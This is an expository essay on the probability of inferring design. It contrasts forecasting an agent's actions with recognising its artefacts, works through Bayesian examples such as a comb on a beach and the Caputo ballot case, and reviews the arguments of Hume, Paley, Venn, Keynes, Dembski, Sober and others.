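# Forecasting what an unknown agent will do and recognising what it has made

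## Two questions about an unknown agent

An agent is a system that chooses actions based on its goals and beliefs. Its goals are what it tries to bring about, its beliefs are what it takes to be true, and its capacities are what it can do. People are the most familiar agents, but investigators often know very little about the agent they are studying. Archaeologists study makers who left no writing, detectives look for culprits who want to stay hidden, and some astronomers search for signs of intelligence on other planets.

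Forecasting means predicting what an agent will do, while recognition means inferring from a finished thing whether an agent made it and, if so, which one. It follows from the rules of probability that not knowing an agent's goals can ruin a forecast but leave recognition almost unaffected. People may therefore be able to recognise something as the work of a mind even if nobody could have predicted it.

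Forecasting what an agent will do is harder without knowing what it wants, believes and can do. Suppose a woman wants to untangle her hair, believes a comb would do it, and can cut fine teeth into bone. A neighbour who knows all this can reasonably expect her to make a comb. But she may plait her hair instead if she has never seen or imagined a comb, or trade for one if she cannot carve.

Recognising an artefact, unlike forecasting, means showing that a design hypothesis does better than its rivals. An artefact is an object or signal that an agent made or altered on purpose, and a design hypothesis is the claim that an agent intentionally produced a particular object, signal or pattern. A rival process is one that might have produced the same thing without anyone intending it, such as wind, water or growth. The thing may also be an unintended by-product of action. A rubbish heap, for example,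 is good evidence of people, though none of them set out to make a heap.

### Bayes's theorem in odds form

The prior is the probability that someone gives to a hypothesis before considering the evidence in question. The likelihood is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true, which differs from the everyday sense of the word, the probability of the hypothesis itself. If it rained in the night, a wet pavement is almost certain, so the hypothesis that it rained has a likelihood near 1. But a wet pavement is still poor evidence of rain on a street where a shopkeeper hoses the pavement every morning.

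The likelihood ratio is the likelihood of one hypothesis divided by that of another. It measures which way the evidence points and how strongly. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, combines it with the priors. Write D for the design hypothesis, R for the rival process, E for the evidence, and P(E | D) for the probability of E given D. Then:

P(D | E) / P(R | E) = [P(D) / P(R)] × [P(E | D) / P(E | R)]

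In words, the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

### A carver and a comb

If a carver is equally likely to make any of 1,000 things from a piece of bone, a forecaster who predicts a comb has a 0.1% chance of being right, and no other guess would do better.

A walker finds a comb-shaped piece of bone on a beach and wonders whether a carver or the sea shaped it. Suppose that a carver gives a piece of bone this shape once in 1,000 cases, and weathering does so once in 1,000,000,000. The shape is then a million times more likely if a carver worked the bone than if the sea did. Suppose too that carved bones are rare here, with one for every thousand that the sea has shaped. The prior odds of a carver are then 1 to 1,000, and multiplying them by a million gives odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour, a probability of about 99.9%.

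We can check the formula by counting. Prior odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of weathering mean a trillion weathered bones for every billion carved ones. Among these, the carvers will have made about a million combs and the sea about a thousand comb shapes, so about 1,000 of every 1,001 comb-shaped bones come from a carver.

The same 0.001 enters both calculations. For the forecaster it is the whole answer, and a poor one, because a forecast is only useful if some outcome takes a large share of the probability. For the walker it is one side of a comparison, and what counts is how far it exceeds one in a billion. The walker does not need to know why the carver wanted a comb. Nor does finding the comb turn the walker into a forecaster: if the carver chooses afresh each time, a guess about the next piece still has a 0.1% chance. (Coarser forecasts can do better, as when a spectator expects the stronger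 chess player to win without knowing the moves.)

### When the numbers are missing

The example assumes rough knowledge of the maker's range of products and of how the rival process behaves. The table keeps the prior odds at 1 to 1,000 and changes one likelihood at a time.

| Chance that a carver makes a comb | Chance that the rival process makes a comb shape | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a carver after the find |
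|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1,000,000 | 1,000 to 1 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 1,000 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 1 | 1 to 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1,000 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 to 1,000 |

The likelihoods don't need to be precise. If either is off by a factor of ten, the walker still has odds of 100 to 1 or better. If one is off by a factor of a thousand in the wrong direction, the odds fall to even, and with a further factor of a thousand the comb provides no evidence.

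The walker may be unsure whether the local carvers had any use for combs. If there is a 50% chance that they made combs at the old rate and a 50% chance that they never made any, the likelihood is the average of the two cases, 1 in 2,000, and the final odds are 500 to 1. Uncertainty about goals therefore does little to weaken the case for design, provided that the comb still has a reasonable probability after the walker averages over the possibilities. But if nobody can say what that probability is, the design hypothesis has no likelihood and there is no ratio to calculate. The philosopher Elliott Sober bases his objection to design arguments on this problem.

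Ignorance of the rival process is harder to notice. Suppose one bone in a million on the beach is a fish jaw that looks just like a comb. The correct odds between a carver and the fish are then about even. A walker who has never heard of the fish will still put the odds at 1,000 to 1 in favour of a carver, and checking the arithmetic won't reveal the mistake.

### Hume and Paley

Both kinds of ignorance mattered in the dispute over the argument from design, which first made recognition a philosophical problem. The argument infers a divine designer from the order of nature. In David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), a character called Cleanthes compares the world to a great machine made up of smaller machines, and argues that like effects have like causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Arguments for God's Existence* lists Hume's replies. The world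 may resemble a living organism more than a machine. Chance or some other cause might have produced the order. If there was a designer, the visible flaws would fit an amateur or a committee as well as a perfect God. And nobody has experience of other universes much like this one that are known to be designed, so there is no basis for a general rule.

In terms of the carver example, Hume denied that anyone knew either likelihood. People have watched carvers and beaches, but no one has watched a maker of universes or a process that might produce a universe without one.

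William Paley, an English clergyman, gave the argument its most famous form in *Natural Theology* (1802). Someone who finds a watch on a heath may not suppose, as they might of a stone, that it has always lain there, because its parts fit together for a purpose. Readers usually take this as an analogy between watches and eyes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a different reading, in which Paley uses the watch to work out which features prove a maker and then finds the same features in the eye. On that reading, he must assume that unguided nature cannot produce such features, which amounts to setting the likelihood of the rival process at zero.

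That premise failed when biologists described how natural selection builds eyes without anyone intending them. Paley had been in the same position as the walker who had not heard of the fish. His reasoning about the watch still holds, because people are known to make watches and no known natural process does. According to the same article, arguments of this sort are largely unproblematic when they concern things that nature clearly would not produce, or when the supposed designer is itself a natural being, human or alien.

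### Venn and Keynes on the designer's motives

The English logician John Venn moved the subject from theology to probability theory. In *The Logic of Chance*, Venn (1866) complained that people who call an event improbable often treat several questions as one. Suppose a pair of dice shows double six four times in a row. The chance of guessing this beforehand is 1 in 1,679,616, but we can't work out from that figure alone how often such a run comes from fair dice rather than loaded ones.

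His other example is closer to the walker's problem. A man hides a banknote in one book of a large library and leaves the room. A stranger comes in, goes straight to that book and takes it away. Hardly anyone would have guessed which book the stranger would take. This bears on how the stranger chose, but it is no reason to disbelieve the report. Venn remarked that few people who behave like this will have picked the book at random, and that most will somehow have found out what was in it. He added that nobody has statistics on such cases, and that he would rather judge from the particular circumstances anyway.

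Venn was just as wary of invented priors. If someone draws a white ball from a bag of ten balls, the textbook chance that it was the only white one is 1 in 55. This assumes that bags with every number of white balls from one to ten turn up equally often. Venn called the assumption arbitrary because no one's experience of bags supports it.

Venn took up the question of motives later, in the third edition of 1888, which he rewrote and enlarged. There he said that deciding between chance and design requires knowing how often each kind of agency operates (the priors) and how probable the result is under each (the likelihoods). One of his examples is a school class list that reads Brown, Jones, Robinson, Smith, which could be in alphabetical order or in order of merit. Four names ranked by merit fall into alphabetical order by accident once in 24 times, so even if nine lists in ten follow merit,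 the odds are 24 to 9 that this one is alphabetical.

The calculation is easy because a teacher who means to list names alphabetically will almost certainly do so. For ten coins lying heads up on a table, Venn saw that we would also need to know who had been in the room and whether they would have had any motive for arranging coins.

Venn's hardest case was the Great Pyramid. The astronomer Charles Piazzi Smyth claimed that its proportions deliberately record the number π, because the ratio of the base's perimeter to the height matches the ratio of a circle's circumference to its radius. Venn supposed, for the sake of argument, that only one in 10,000 possible heights would fit so well. But he doubted that the builders knew π with any precision, and saw no reason for them to record it in a building if they did. He preferred the suggestion that they might have drawn a circle with the intended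 height as its radius, laid a cord around it, and pulled the cord into a square to mark the base. This would give the exact ratio without anyone knowing or caring about π. An observer could therefore be right that the proportion came from a deliberate procedure but wrong about what the builders had in mind.

Venn still thought the method required some understanding of the agent's knowledge and interests. He limited it to finite minds, and in practice to beings like us, because they are the only agents for whom we can judge which results would seem worth producing.

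The economist John Maynard Keynes thought the main difficulty was how probable the agent was before the event. In *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes (1921) described the design argument as starting from an event that would be very improbable on the other information available, but that one might reasonably have predicted by assuming a conscious agent with motives of a certain kind and sufficient powers. The motives are thus part of the hypothesis. Keynes argued that the agent's prior probability is missing, and that unless it is appreciable, the agent cannot be appreciably probable after the event either. A man who finds a watch on a desert island, or the name John Smith traced in the sand, may use the argument because he already knows that people exist and that one of them might have landed there.

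Keynes overstated this. A large enough likelihood ratio can outweigh a small prior, as the comb example shows. His point holds when the prior is zero or when nobody has any basis for giving it a value.

Adding the motive to the hypothesis does not remove the problem either. If the hypothesis is that a carver *who set out to make a comb* shaped the bone, its likelihood is close to 1, a thousand times higher than before. But only one carver's piece in a thousand begins with that intention, so the prior odds fall from 1:1,000 to 1:1,000,000, and the result is again 1,000:1. The factor of a thousand lowers the prior if the motive is assumed, and the likelihood if it is left open. In both cases the walker needs a rough idea of how often carvers want combs, but does not need to know what this carver wanted.

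Even that rough idea may be missing for agents unlike any yet observed. Keynes asked whether any evidence could persuade people that a tree felt amusement, even if it laughed every time they made a joke. Yet he thought it reasonable to believe that dogs are conscious, though they differ from people, and admitted that he could not say how closely something must resemble people for such a belief to be reasonable.

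## Comparing design with its rivals

An investigator can decide whether an agent designed something by describing the evidence, listing the rival processes, estimating how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, and comparing the results. This was nearly enough for the comb on the beach. In real cases, people disagree about which rivals to include and how anyone could know the probability of the evidence given design.

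Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic county clerk in New Jersey, was responsible for determining which party would be listed first on the ballot, a position that gives a small advantage. He said he drew lots fairly, but the Democrats were listed first in 40 of 41 elections.

Caputo's results can be described narrowly, by their exact order, or broadly, as a record of at least 40 Democratic wins. If the draws were fair, the exact order had a probability of about 1 in 2 trillion, as did every other order, and a record of at least 40 Democratic wins had a probability of about 1 in 50 billion. If the design hypothesis assumes that a cheating clerk would put his own party first 95% of the time, the corresponding probabilities are about 0.6% and 39%. The likelihood ratio for design over fair draws is roughly 14 billion on the narrow description and 20 billion on the broad one, so the choice makes little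 difference here, provided that the investigator uses the same description for both hypotheses.

The list of rivals matters more. Perhaps Caputo innocently used a lopsided device, such as a roulette wheel on which double zero stood for the Republicans and the other 37 numbers for the Democrats. The exact order then has a likelihood of about 0.9%, slightly higher than if he cheated. We can't tell from the record which he did. If we still suspect him of cheating, our reason is a prior judgement that honest clerks hardly ever use such a wheel.

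### Eliminating law and chance

William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, proposed a method that does without a likelihood for design. He belongs to the intelligent design movement, whose members argue that an intelligent cause best explains some features of living things. In *The Design Inference* (1998), he argued that specified events of small probability are the mark of such a cause. His "explanatory filter" has three steps:

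1. If the event is highly probable, attribute it to a regularity, such as a law of nature.
2. If it isn't, ask how probable it would be by chance and whether it is "specified". Attribute it to chance unless it is both specified and sufficiently improbable.
3. Attribute whatever remains to design.

An event is specified if it matches a pattern that someone could have stated independently of the event. An archer who hits a small target probably aimed at it, but anyone can paint a target around an arrow that has already landed. People can still discover an independent pattern after the event. Codebreakers find the key only after intercepting the message, and a key that turns gibberish into sentences leaves no doubt that somebody wrote them.

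Dembski calls the combination specified complexity. An object has it if it matches a highly improbable pattern that is given independently of the object. In *Another Way to Detect Design*, an article for Metanexus, he illustrated this with examples made of letters. A long random string is complex but unspecified, the word "the" is specified but too short to be complex, and a Shakespeare sonnet is both.

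Fitelson, Stephens and Sober, in *How Not to Detect Design* (1999), use a lottery to explain how improbable Dembski thinks an event must be before we can reject chance. Jones has one of 10,000 tickets and wins. We don't conclude that someone rigged the draw, and Dembski thinks this is because there have been many other lotteries. His rule is to reject chance only if an event of this kind would probably not have happened even once in all the opportunities there have ever been. With 10,000 tickets in each lottery, the rule doesn't let us reject chance once there have been about 7,000 draws.

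Dembski also calculated a limit for the universe as a whole. He multiplied generous estimates of the number of particles (10⁸⁰), the duration of the universe in seconds (10²⁵) and the number of changes a particle can undergo each second (10⁴⁵). He argues that nobody could ever specify more events than the product, 10¹⁵⁰, so he rejects chance as the explanation for any specified event with a probability below 1 in 2 × 10¹⁵⁰.

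Dembski published a second edition in 2023 with Winston Ewert as co-author. It has a new criterion, algorithmic specified complexity, as the blog The Panda's Thumb noted in *Dembski and Ewert wish upon a star* (2024). The formula is:

SC(X | H) = I(X | H) − D(X)

Here I(X | H) is the improbability of X on the chance hypothesis H, measured in bits. A fair coin landing heads has an improbability of one bit, and ten heads in a row have an improbability of ten bits. D(X) is the length of a description of X, also in bits. Subtracting D(X) penalises long descriptions, because with enough words one can fit a description to almost anything.

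A post on the Peaceful Science forum, *Dembski: Building a Better Definition of Intelligent Design*, quotes a calculation from the book. Researchers had estimated that about 1 in 10¹¹ random proteins of a certain length will bind to ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells, which is an improbability of about 36 bits. The two-word description "binds ATP" is 40 bits long, at 20 bits a word. Subtracting this from the improbability gives about −4 bits, so the protein does not have specified complexity.

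Caputo's record also has an improbability of about 36 bits. At 20 bits a word, even a two-word description takes 40 bits and leaves no surplus. A code with a smaller vocabulary might leave one, so the result depends on the language. Fitelson and colleagues had raised this objection to the first edition, where Dembski required that the observer be able to construct the pattern using the available language and computing methods. They replied that Caputo's results count against a fair draw whatever the language, because they are far more probable if he cheated.

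### Why a low probability refutes nothing by itself

The most serious criticism of the filter is that its user works out how probable the evidence is by chance, but never how probable it is by design. Sober, in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* (2002), explains why this is a mistake. An event that a theory rules out shows that the theory is false, but an event that a theory makes very improbable doesn't show that the theory is probably false. The chance of drawing the seven of hearts from a normal pack is 1 in 52, yet someone who draws it has no reason to doubt that the pack is normal.

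Even a much smaller probability need not count against chance. If a roulette wheel with 38 numbers produces 100 double zeros in 3,800 spins, the result is exactly what we should expect from a fair wheel. But the particular sequence of double zeros and other results has a probability of about 1 in 10²⁰¹, which is far below Dembski's limit.

Dembski would agree about the wheel, since the sequence matches no independent pattern. This is why he requires a specification. But requiring a pattern doesn't solve the problem. Fitelson and colleagues imagine an urn that someone has filled from one of two buckets, so that either 10% or 1% of its balls are green. Seven of the ten balls drawn are green. This would happen about once in 114,000 times with the 10% bucket and once in 860 billion times with the 1% bucket. Both probabilities are tiny, and "mostly green" is a simple pattern, but one of the two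 hypotheses must be true. The draw favours the 10% bucket by a factor of about 7.5 million.

An event that is improbable under a hypothesis need not count against it at all, as Sober shows with an example from the statistician Richard Royall. A man owns two urns, one with 2% white balls and one with 0.0001%. His valet brings him one of them, and he draws a white ball. This was improbable if the urn was the first, but 20,000 times less probable if it was the second, so the ball is strong evidence that the valet brought the first.

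Sober concludes that evidence is comparative when hypotheses make only probabilistic predictions. The rule behind this, which philosophers call the law of likelihood, is that an observation favours whichever hypothesis makes it more probable.

Sober finds the same error on both sides of the dispute over evolution. The biologist Richard Dawkins proposed rejecting any theory on which life had less than a 1 in 100 billion billion chance of arising on Earth, because there are about that many planets. Sober replies that the Earth may have been less favourable to life than the average suitable planet, in which case even a true theory could put the chance lower than that. The biochemist Michael Behe argues that unguided evolution is very unlikely to produce systems that fail without any one of their parts, such as the machinery that drives a bacterium's flagellum. Sober disputes some of this, but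 his main objection is that Behe never says how probable these systems would be if someone had designed them.

The rule about lotteries goes wrong in the same way. If Jones's lottery were the only one ever held, and the filter's other conditions were met, someone using the filter would have to conclude that the lottery was unfair merely because Jones won. If there had been thousands of other lotteries, they would have to attribute the win to chance even after learning that Jones's cousin Nicholas Caputo had rigged similar draws. How suspicious we should be depends on how plausible the alternative is and how well it fits the result, and the number of lotteries elsewhere in the universe is a poor substitute for knowing this.

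### Arbuthnot's birth records

The physician John Arbuthnot made a similar inference almost three centuries before Dembski. In 1710 he published an argument for divine providence based on London's christening records, which showed more boys than girls in each of the 82 years from 1629 to 1710. If boys and girls were equally likely to be in the majority each year, the chance of this was (1/2)⁸², or about 1 in 4.8 × 10²⁴. Arbuthnot rejected chance as the explanation and thought that God had provided extra boys because men lead more dangerous lives, so that there would still be a husband for every woman.

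Arbuthnot went further than the filter requires, since he said what the designer wanted and why this would lead to more boys. The evidence overwhelmingly favours his hypothesis over a fair coin. But he left out the rival hypothesis that each baby has a 51.6% chance of being a boy, which is close to the proportion in his records. Under that hypothesis, in a city with 10,000 births a year, there is about a 94% chance that boys would outnumber girls in all 82 years.

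The English statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher offered an explanation of why the chance should be above one half in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930). Every child has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation have as many children in total as the females. If males are scarce, the average male has more children than the average female. Parents with an inherited tendency to produce sons will then have more grandchildren, and the tendency will spread until males are no longer scarce. If females are scarce, a tendency to produce daughters will spread in the same way.

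In Fisher's account, the two sexes end up receiving equal shares of the resources parents devote to their young, which need not mean equal numbers at birth. Boys were more likely than girls to die in childhood, and a child who dies early receives less from its parents than one they raise to adulthood. The average newborn boy therefore received less than the average newborn girl, so equal shares meant that slightly more boys were born.

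The birth records still rule out a fair coin. But they hardly favour providence over natural selection, because a surplus of boys is to be expected on both hypotheses. Arbuthnot had shown that one process without intention was wrong, and had taken this to show that all of them were. (Fisher also developed the statistical tests that Dembski says he is extending. Such a test would reject the fair coin, and Fisher's own biology shows how far that result is from establishing a designer.)

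### Dembski's replies

Dembski answered his critics in a three-part article, also for Metanexus. Fitelson and colleagues had complained that nobody could use the filter without believing that they had a complete list of the chance processes that might explain an event, so even Paley could not infer a watchmaker if he admitted that he might have missed one. In the third part, Dembski replies that an investigator only needs to eliminate the chance hypotheses relevant to the inquiry. We can conclude that someone knew the combination of a lock without considering a bizarre process that always produces the right numbers. An investigator may miss a relevant hypothesis and get the wrong answer, but all empirical inquiry has this risk.

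This is a reasonable defence against the charge of demanding omniscience, and it fits Arbuthnot's mistake. But the risk is greater when someone infers design by eliminating its rivals than when they compare it with them. Fisher's work refuted Arbuthnot's claim that only providence remained, but it would not have refuted the weaker claim that providence explained the records better than a fair coin.

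Dembski also denies that we need a rival hypothesis before we can reject one. We can reject the idea that the moon is made of cheese without first proposing that it is made of nylon. This is true, but observation contradicts the consequences of the cheese hypothesis, and Sober limits his thesis to hypotheses that make the evidence improbable but not impossible.

The two urns in the Metanexus reply are a better example. Half the balls in one urn are white, and 70% in the other. Someone draws a ball from one of the urns a thousand times, putting it back each time, and every ball is white. The probability of this is roughly 1 in 10³⁰⁰ for the first urn and 1 in 10¹⁵⁵ for the second. By the law of likelihood, the draws very strongly favour the second urn, but Dembski thinks the only sensible conclusion is that nobody drew at random from either.

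Dembski is surely right about what we should conclude, but we conclude it because we can think of another explanation, such as a person who looked into the urn and picked out white balls. Even if only one person in a trillion would do this, it would explain the result far better than either random draw. We had no such explanation in the example with the green balls, so rejecting both buckets would have been a mistake. Dembski's example does show that comparing two hypotheses can hide that both are bad. When every hypothesis on the list makes the evidence extremely improbable, it is worth looking for another, though there may be none.

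Dembski also argues that comparing likelihoods already depends on specified complexity. If a signal from space contains a long sequence of prime numbers, something has to draw attention to that pattern before anyone can tell that the signal is more probable by design than by chance. He similarly asks how his critics know that, in the Caputo case, they should consider all records with at least 40 Democratic wins.

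Investigators often need to notice a pattern before they can estimate a likelihood, but that doesn't make the pattern evidence apart from the likelihoods. In Caputo's case, comparing the likelihoods gave a ratio of 14 billion for the exact order of the results, without grouping them. Inferring a sender from the primes also depends on judging both likelihoods. Someone who wanted to attract attention might well transmit primes, and no known natural process is likely to.

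The filter's reliability also depends on nature being unable to create specified complexity. Dembski accepts that natural processes can pass it on. A Dürer woodcut gets its pattern from ink and a carved block, but the pattern in the block came from Dürer. Dembski argues that natural selection, too, can only pass on specified complexity. Paley needed much the same premise for his argument about the eye, and many biologists reply that natural selection does produce well-adapted structures. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, whether a mindless process can produce a given feature is often an empirical question, which nobody can settle by stipulation.

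Dembski's last reply is that likelihoods of design are subjective and can lead to miscarriages of justice. Fitelson and colleagues had written that the judges found against Caputo. Dembski corrects them, noting that the New Jersey Supreme Court suggested safeguards for future draws but did not conclude that Caputo had cheated. More generally, Dembski says that designers invent things, and that we couldn't predict what an inventor will do without becoming that inventor. He adds that archaeologists recognise tools whose function they don't know, a reply that needs separate discussion.

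Sober and Dembski both think it is often impossible to say what an unknown designer would make. Dembski concludes that we must be able to infer design without a likelihood, whereas Sober concludes that in such cases we cannot infer design.

### Averaging over goals and abilities

Sober's formula for the likelihood of design shows what an investigator would have to know. He divides the design hypothesis into goal-ability pairs, each of which specifies what a possible designer wants and is able to do. Write Gᵢ for one such pair. Then:

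P(E | D) = Σ P(E | Gᵢ & D) × P(Gᵢ | D)

For each pair, we multiply the probability that such a designer would produce the evidence by the probability that the designer, if there is one, is of that kind, and then we add up the results. The pairs must not overlap and must together cover all the possibilities.

Suppose that the walker on the beach knows less about the carvers than before and considers three kinds. The numbers are invented.

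| Goals and abilities of the maker | Probability of this kind, given a maker | Probability that this kind makes the comb | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot cut fine teeth | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Can cut them but seldom wants a comb | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Can cut them and wants combs more often | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.0023 |

The likelihood of design is 0.0023. If the rival process would produce the comb shape once in a million cases, the likelihood ratio is 2,300 in favour of design. If the rival would produce it once in a hundred cases, the ratio is 0.23, and the comb is about four times as probable without a carver. The ratio changes only because the rival's probability does, since the comb and the walker's knowledge of the carvers are the same in both cases.

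Any uncertainty the walker has about the weights in the second column doesn't always matter. The total is an average, so it can't exceed the largest figure in the third column, 0.01. No choice of weights could therefore make the comb evidence for design over a rival that also has a likelihood of 0.01. If the rival's likelihood were one in a million, design's would still be ten times as high even if only one maker in a thousand were of the last kind and none of the others could cut teeth.

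This only works if the walker has some idea of the possible makers. Half the carvers in the table contribute nothing because they lack the skill, and a designer might have the skill but never want a comb. Saying that the designer is very powerful doesn't help much, because an all-powerful being could make any object, so its power gives us no reason to expect one rather than another.

### What an investigator may assume about the designer

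Sober imposes two restrictions to stop investigators from making the likelihood of design as high as they like. They must not infer the designer's goals from the object they are trying to explain. They also need independent support for their auxiliary assumptions, the further claims a hypothesis needs before it has consequences for what we will observe.

Suppose the walker reasons that if someone made this comb, they must have wanted a comb with 23 teeth and been able to make one. The table then shrinks to a single row with a likelihood of 1. The walker could do the same for a pebble or a tangle of seaweed by supposing a maker who wanted exactly that object. The walker could also do this for the rival explanation, since some exact sequence of waves and impacts would have been certain to produce the comb shape. Both likelihoods would then be 1, so comparing them would not favour either explanation.

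The restriction applies to what we assume while testing the design hypothesis. Once we have good reason to think someone made the comb, we can use its shape to work out what it was for.

Auxiliary assumptions need independent support. Suppose someone denies that electric current exists and claims that a spirit lights our lamps. We can't predict from this claim alone when a lamp will light, because the spirit might prefer to light it at midnight or not at all. If the claim's defender may add assumptions without independent support, he can make it fit every observation. He can say that the spirit wants the lamp to light whenever the circuit is closed and has the power to light it, and then, when the bulb burns out, that the spirit wanted darkness.

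The physicist's explanation also needs auxiliary assumptions, for instance about the supply's voltage and the wire's resistance. But an electrician can measure these separately with a meter and test the meter on other circuits. The only evidence for the spirit's wishes is the lamp's behaviour, which is what the wishes were supposed to explain.

Caputo's case meets both requirements. People knew that he was a Democrat, that he controlled the draw and that first place on the ballot was an advantage. They could have known this without seeing any of the 41 results, and it gives some support to the assumption that a cheating clerk would usually put the Democrats first. Arbuthnot had good evidence that men led more dangerous lives, but the births were poor evidence that God wanted to compensate for this, because they were what Arbuthnot was trying to explain. He needed a separate reason to believe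 that God wanted to compensate, or perhaps a new prediction that later records could have confirmed.

Sagan (2015), in *Spór o możliwość wykrywania projektu w naukach przyrodniczych*, argues that this asks for too much. He defends the view that characteristic traces are enough to establish design, even if they reveal nothing about the designer. The police can establish that there has been a murder before they have a suspect. If a non-human intelligence had made the computer on his desk, he would be wrong to think a human had designed it, but just as justified in thinking that someone had.

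These examples show that we don't need to know the designer's identity, which Sober can accept, but not that we can do without any knowledge of the designer's goals and abilities. As Sagan acknowledges, the police assume that a murderer is human, and from this they can infer a great deal about what the murderer might want and be able to do. The argument about the computer depends on the assumption that other intelligences could make the kinds of things we make. To get a likelihood from it, we would also have to assign some probability to their wanting to make such things.

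## Recognising an artefact whose purpose is unknown

During the Second World War, the biologist John Maynard Smith inspected a warehouse full of German military equipment. He and his colleagues often couldn't tell what a machine was for, but they could easily tell that someone had built it. Sober retells the story in *The Design Argument* (2004) because it looks like a counterexample to his own view that investigators need to know something about a designer's goals and abilities to infer design. Sagan (2014) quotes the passage in *Wnioskowanie o projekcie a warunek niezależnej wiedzy o projektancie* while arguing that investigators need no such knowledge.

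The inspectors already had reason to expect artefacts, since nearly everything in a military warehouse is one. But this high prior can't fully explain their certainty that someone had built the machines, because they would have been just as sure if they had found one on a moor.

The inspectors also knew more about the machines' purpose than the story suggests, because they could tell what many of the parts were for. Sober describes the machines as smooth, symmetrical metal containers with switches, dials and gauges. An inspector who has no idea what a machine does can still see that a switch lets an operator change something and that a gauge lets the operator read something.

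### The range of human purposes

Sober replies that the inspectors didn't need to know exactly what the designer wanted. They only had to judge that such features were not too improbable if a human had built the machine. In terms of his goal-ability formula, they could average over what German engineers might have wanted.

Suppose the machine could have been for any of 20 jobs, such as testing radios or aiming guns. For each job, the chance that an engineer would build a metal case with switches and dials is between 1% and 30%. Averaged over the jobs, that chance is at least 1% however the inspectors divide the probability among them, because an average can't be lower than its smallest term. If natural processes produce such a case at most once in a trillion times, the likelihood ratio is at least 10 billion to one in favour of design.

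Sober says much the same about the artefacts of unknown function in anthropology museums, which resemble other things people have made. The philosopher Robert Pennock, whom Sagan also quotes, thinks archaeologists can recognise such objects because they know something about how people make things and have a sense of what they might want them for.

Sagan objects that Europeans who first saw the Egyptian pyramids had no doubt that someone had built them, even though they didn't know how anyone could have. This shows that we can infer design without knowing the method of construction. But we can judge that the makers were probably able to build something even if we don't know how they did it. If a large population can cut and drag stone, it's fairly probable that they can also pile it up.

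Sober's answer is less helpful if the makers weren't human. He thinks we should be less confident about inferring design the less the supposed designer resembles us. But he allows that if aliens had evolved through the same kind of process as humans, fewer hypotheses about their minds would be plausible. Pennock expects aliens to be harder to recognise than people, and animal or machine intelligence to be harder still.

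### Counting what known makers do

The philosopher Lydia McGrew tried to avoid the question of motives. In *Testability, Likelihoods, and Design* (2004), she argued that we can often estimate the likelihood of design from how frequently agents we know of make a certain kind of thing.

A park ranger might wonder whether hikers or a rockfall left a stack of five flat stones. Hikers build stacks to mark a path, to remember someone or to pass the time, but the ranger can compare the two explanations without knowing the purpose. If 30% of the heaps that hikers make are stacks like this one, and one in 10 million rockfalls leaves one, the likelihood ratio is 3 million to 1 in favour of hikers.

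The ranger has estimated the same quantity as Sober's formula. The formula adds up the contributions of the different motives, while a count of real heaps already includes them in the proportions found among real hikers. The ranger can therefore ignore motives, but applying the figure to anyone else is risky. Suppose a third of the heaps come from people marking the path, who build a stack nine times in ten, and the rest come from children at play, who never do. The total is 30%, as before. But on a mountain where only children make heaps, the correct figure is zero.

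McGrew argues that data about human makers are still of some use when the maker isn't human. This view has some merit, because people are the only makers of machines that anyone has observed, and it's reasonable to start from the nearest known case if there is no particular reason to expect a difference. An estimate based on human makers can also be far too high without changing the conclusion, if the rival process is improbable enough.

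The billions of people who have made things are a poor sample of possible makers, because they share an ancestry, have similar bodies and copied much of their technology from one another. Counting more of them gives a more precise figure for humans but tells us hardly anything about other minds. Chimpanzees and crows also make tools, but nobody has seen one cut a gear. The frequency an investigator gets therefore depends on whether these animals are included, and counting more cases can't settle whether they should be.

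It's also unclear how broadly to describe what we are counting. Sagan reports an example of Dembski's, in which a sealed device displays zeros and ones at random. One day it starts to display, in code, solutions to unsolved mathematical problems, a formula for a cancer drug and plans for unknown technologies. Dembski uses this against Hume's view that such inferences must rest on past experience, because it would be absurd not to infer design even though nobody has ever seen an agent produce these things.

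Past experience helps us recognise a coded message that contains a cure for cancer. People often send messages in code, and they care about mathematics and cancer. No past message has contained a cure for cancer, but messages often solve a problem someone wants solved. The broader description is clearly the better one to use when counting past cases, and we can choose it because we understand the message. We may have no such guide for a machine whose purpose we don't know.

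McGrew thinks frequencies can also supply a likelihood for objects that fail if any one part is missing. Behe says some systems in living things are like this. He adds, in a passage that Sagan quotes, that biochemists now routinely design biochemical systems. This is good evidence that intelligent agents can make such systems, but it's no evidence that any agent was around to do so billions of years ago, or that natural selection couldn't have produced them.

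In reply, Dembski asks us to suppose that aliens land, prove that they seeded life on Earth, and build a complex organism in front of us. If design is then the better explanation, he asks, why wasn't it before, when the organisms were exactly the same? It wasn't because we would have learned only then of an agent with the ability and the opportunity to make them. Similarly, if the police find a man whose boots match a print in a flower bed, the case against him gets stronger even though the print is the same.

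### Inferring the purpose from the object

Sober holds that investigators may not infer a designer's goals from an object while still testing whether it had a designer. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Bert Leuridan argue in *Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* (online 2022) that this restriction would also rule out everyday reasoning that is clearly valid.

Suppose a man leaves ten stones jumbled on his garden wall and later finds them in order from smallest to largest. He doesn't know anyone who likes sorting stones. He concludes that someone moved them and wanted them in order of size. He has inferred both the agent and the goal from the same stones, which Sober seems to forbid.

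Whether he is justified in doing this depends on how probable he thinks the goal is. The probability that ten stones fall into this order by chance is 1 in 3,628,800. He can't assume that anyone who moved them would have wanted exactly this order, just as the walker couldn't assume a maker who wanted a comb with 23 teeth. But if he supposes that one in 1,000 people who rearrange stones would sort them this way, the likelihood ratio is about 3,600 in favour of design, which is strong evidence that someone moved them.

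His figure of one in 1,000 is a guess based on his general experience of people, who do sometimes sort things. Sober might accept this as independent support, since he says he doesn't require evidence of the designer's exact goals. Boudry and Leuridan are right if Sober's restriction requires separate evidence for the particular goal. If rough knowledge of the kind of agent is enough, Sober disagrees with them less.

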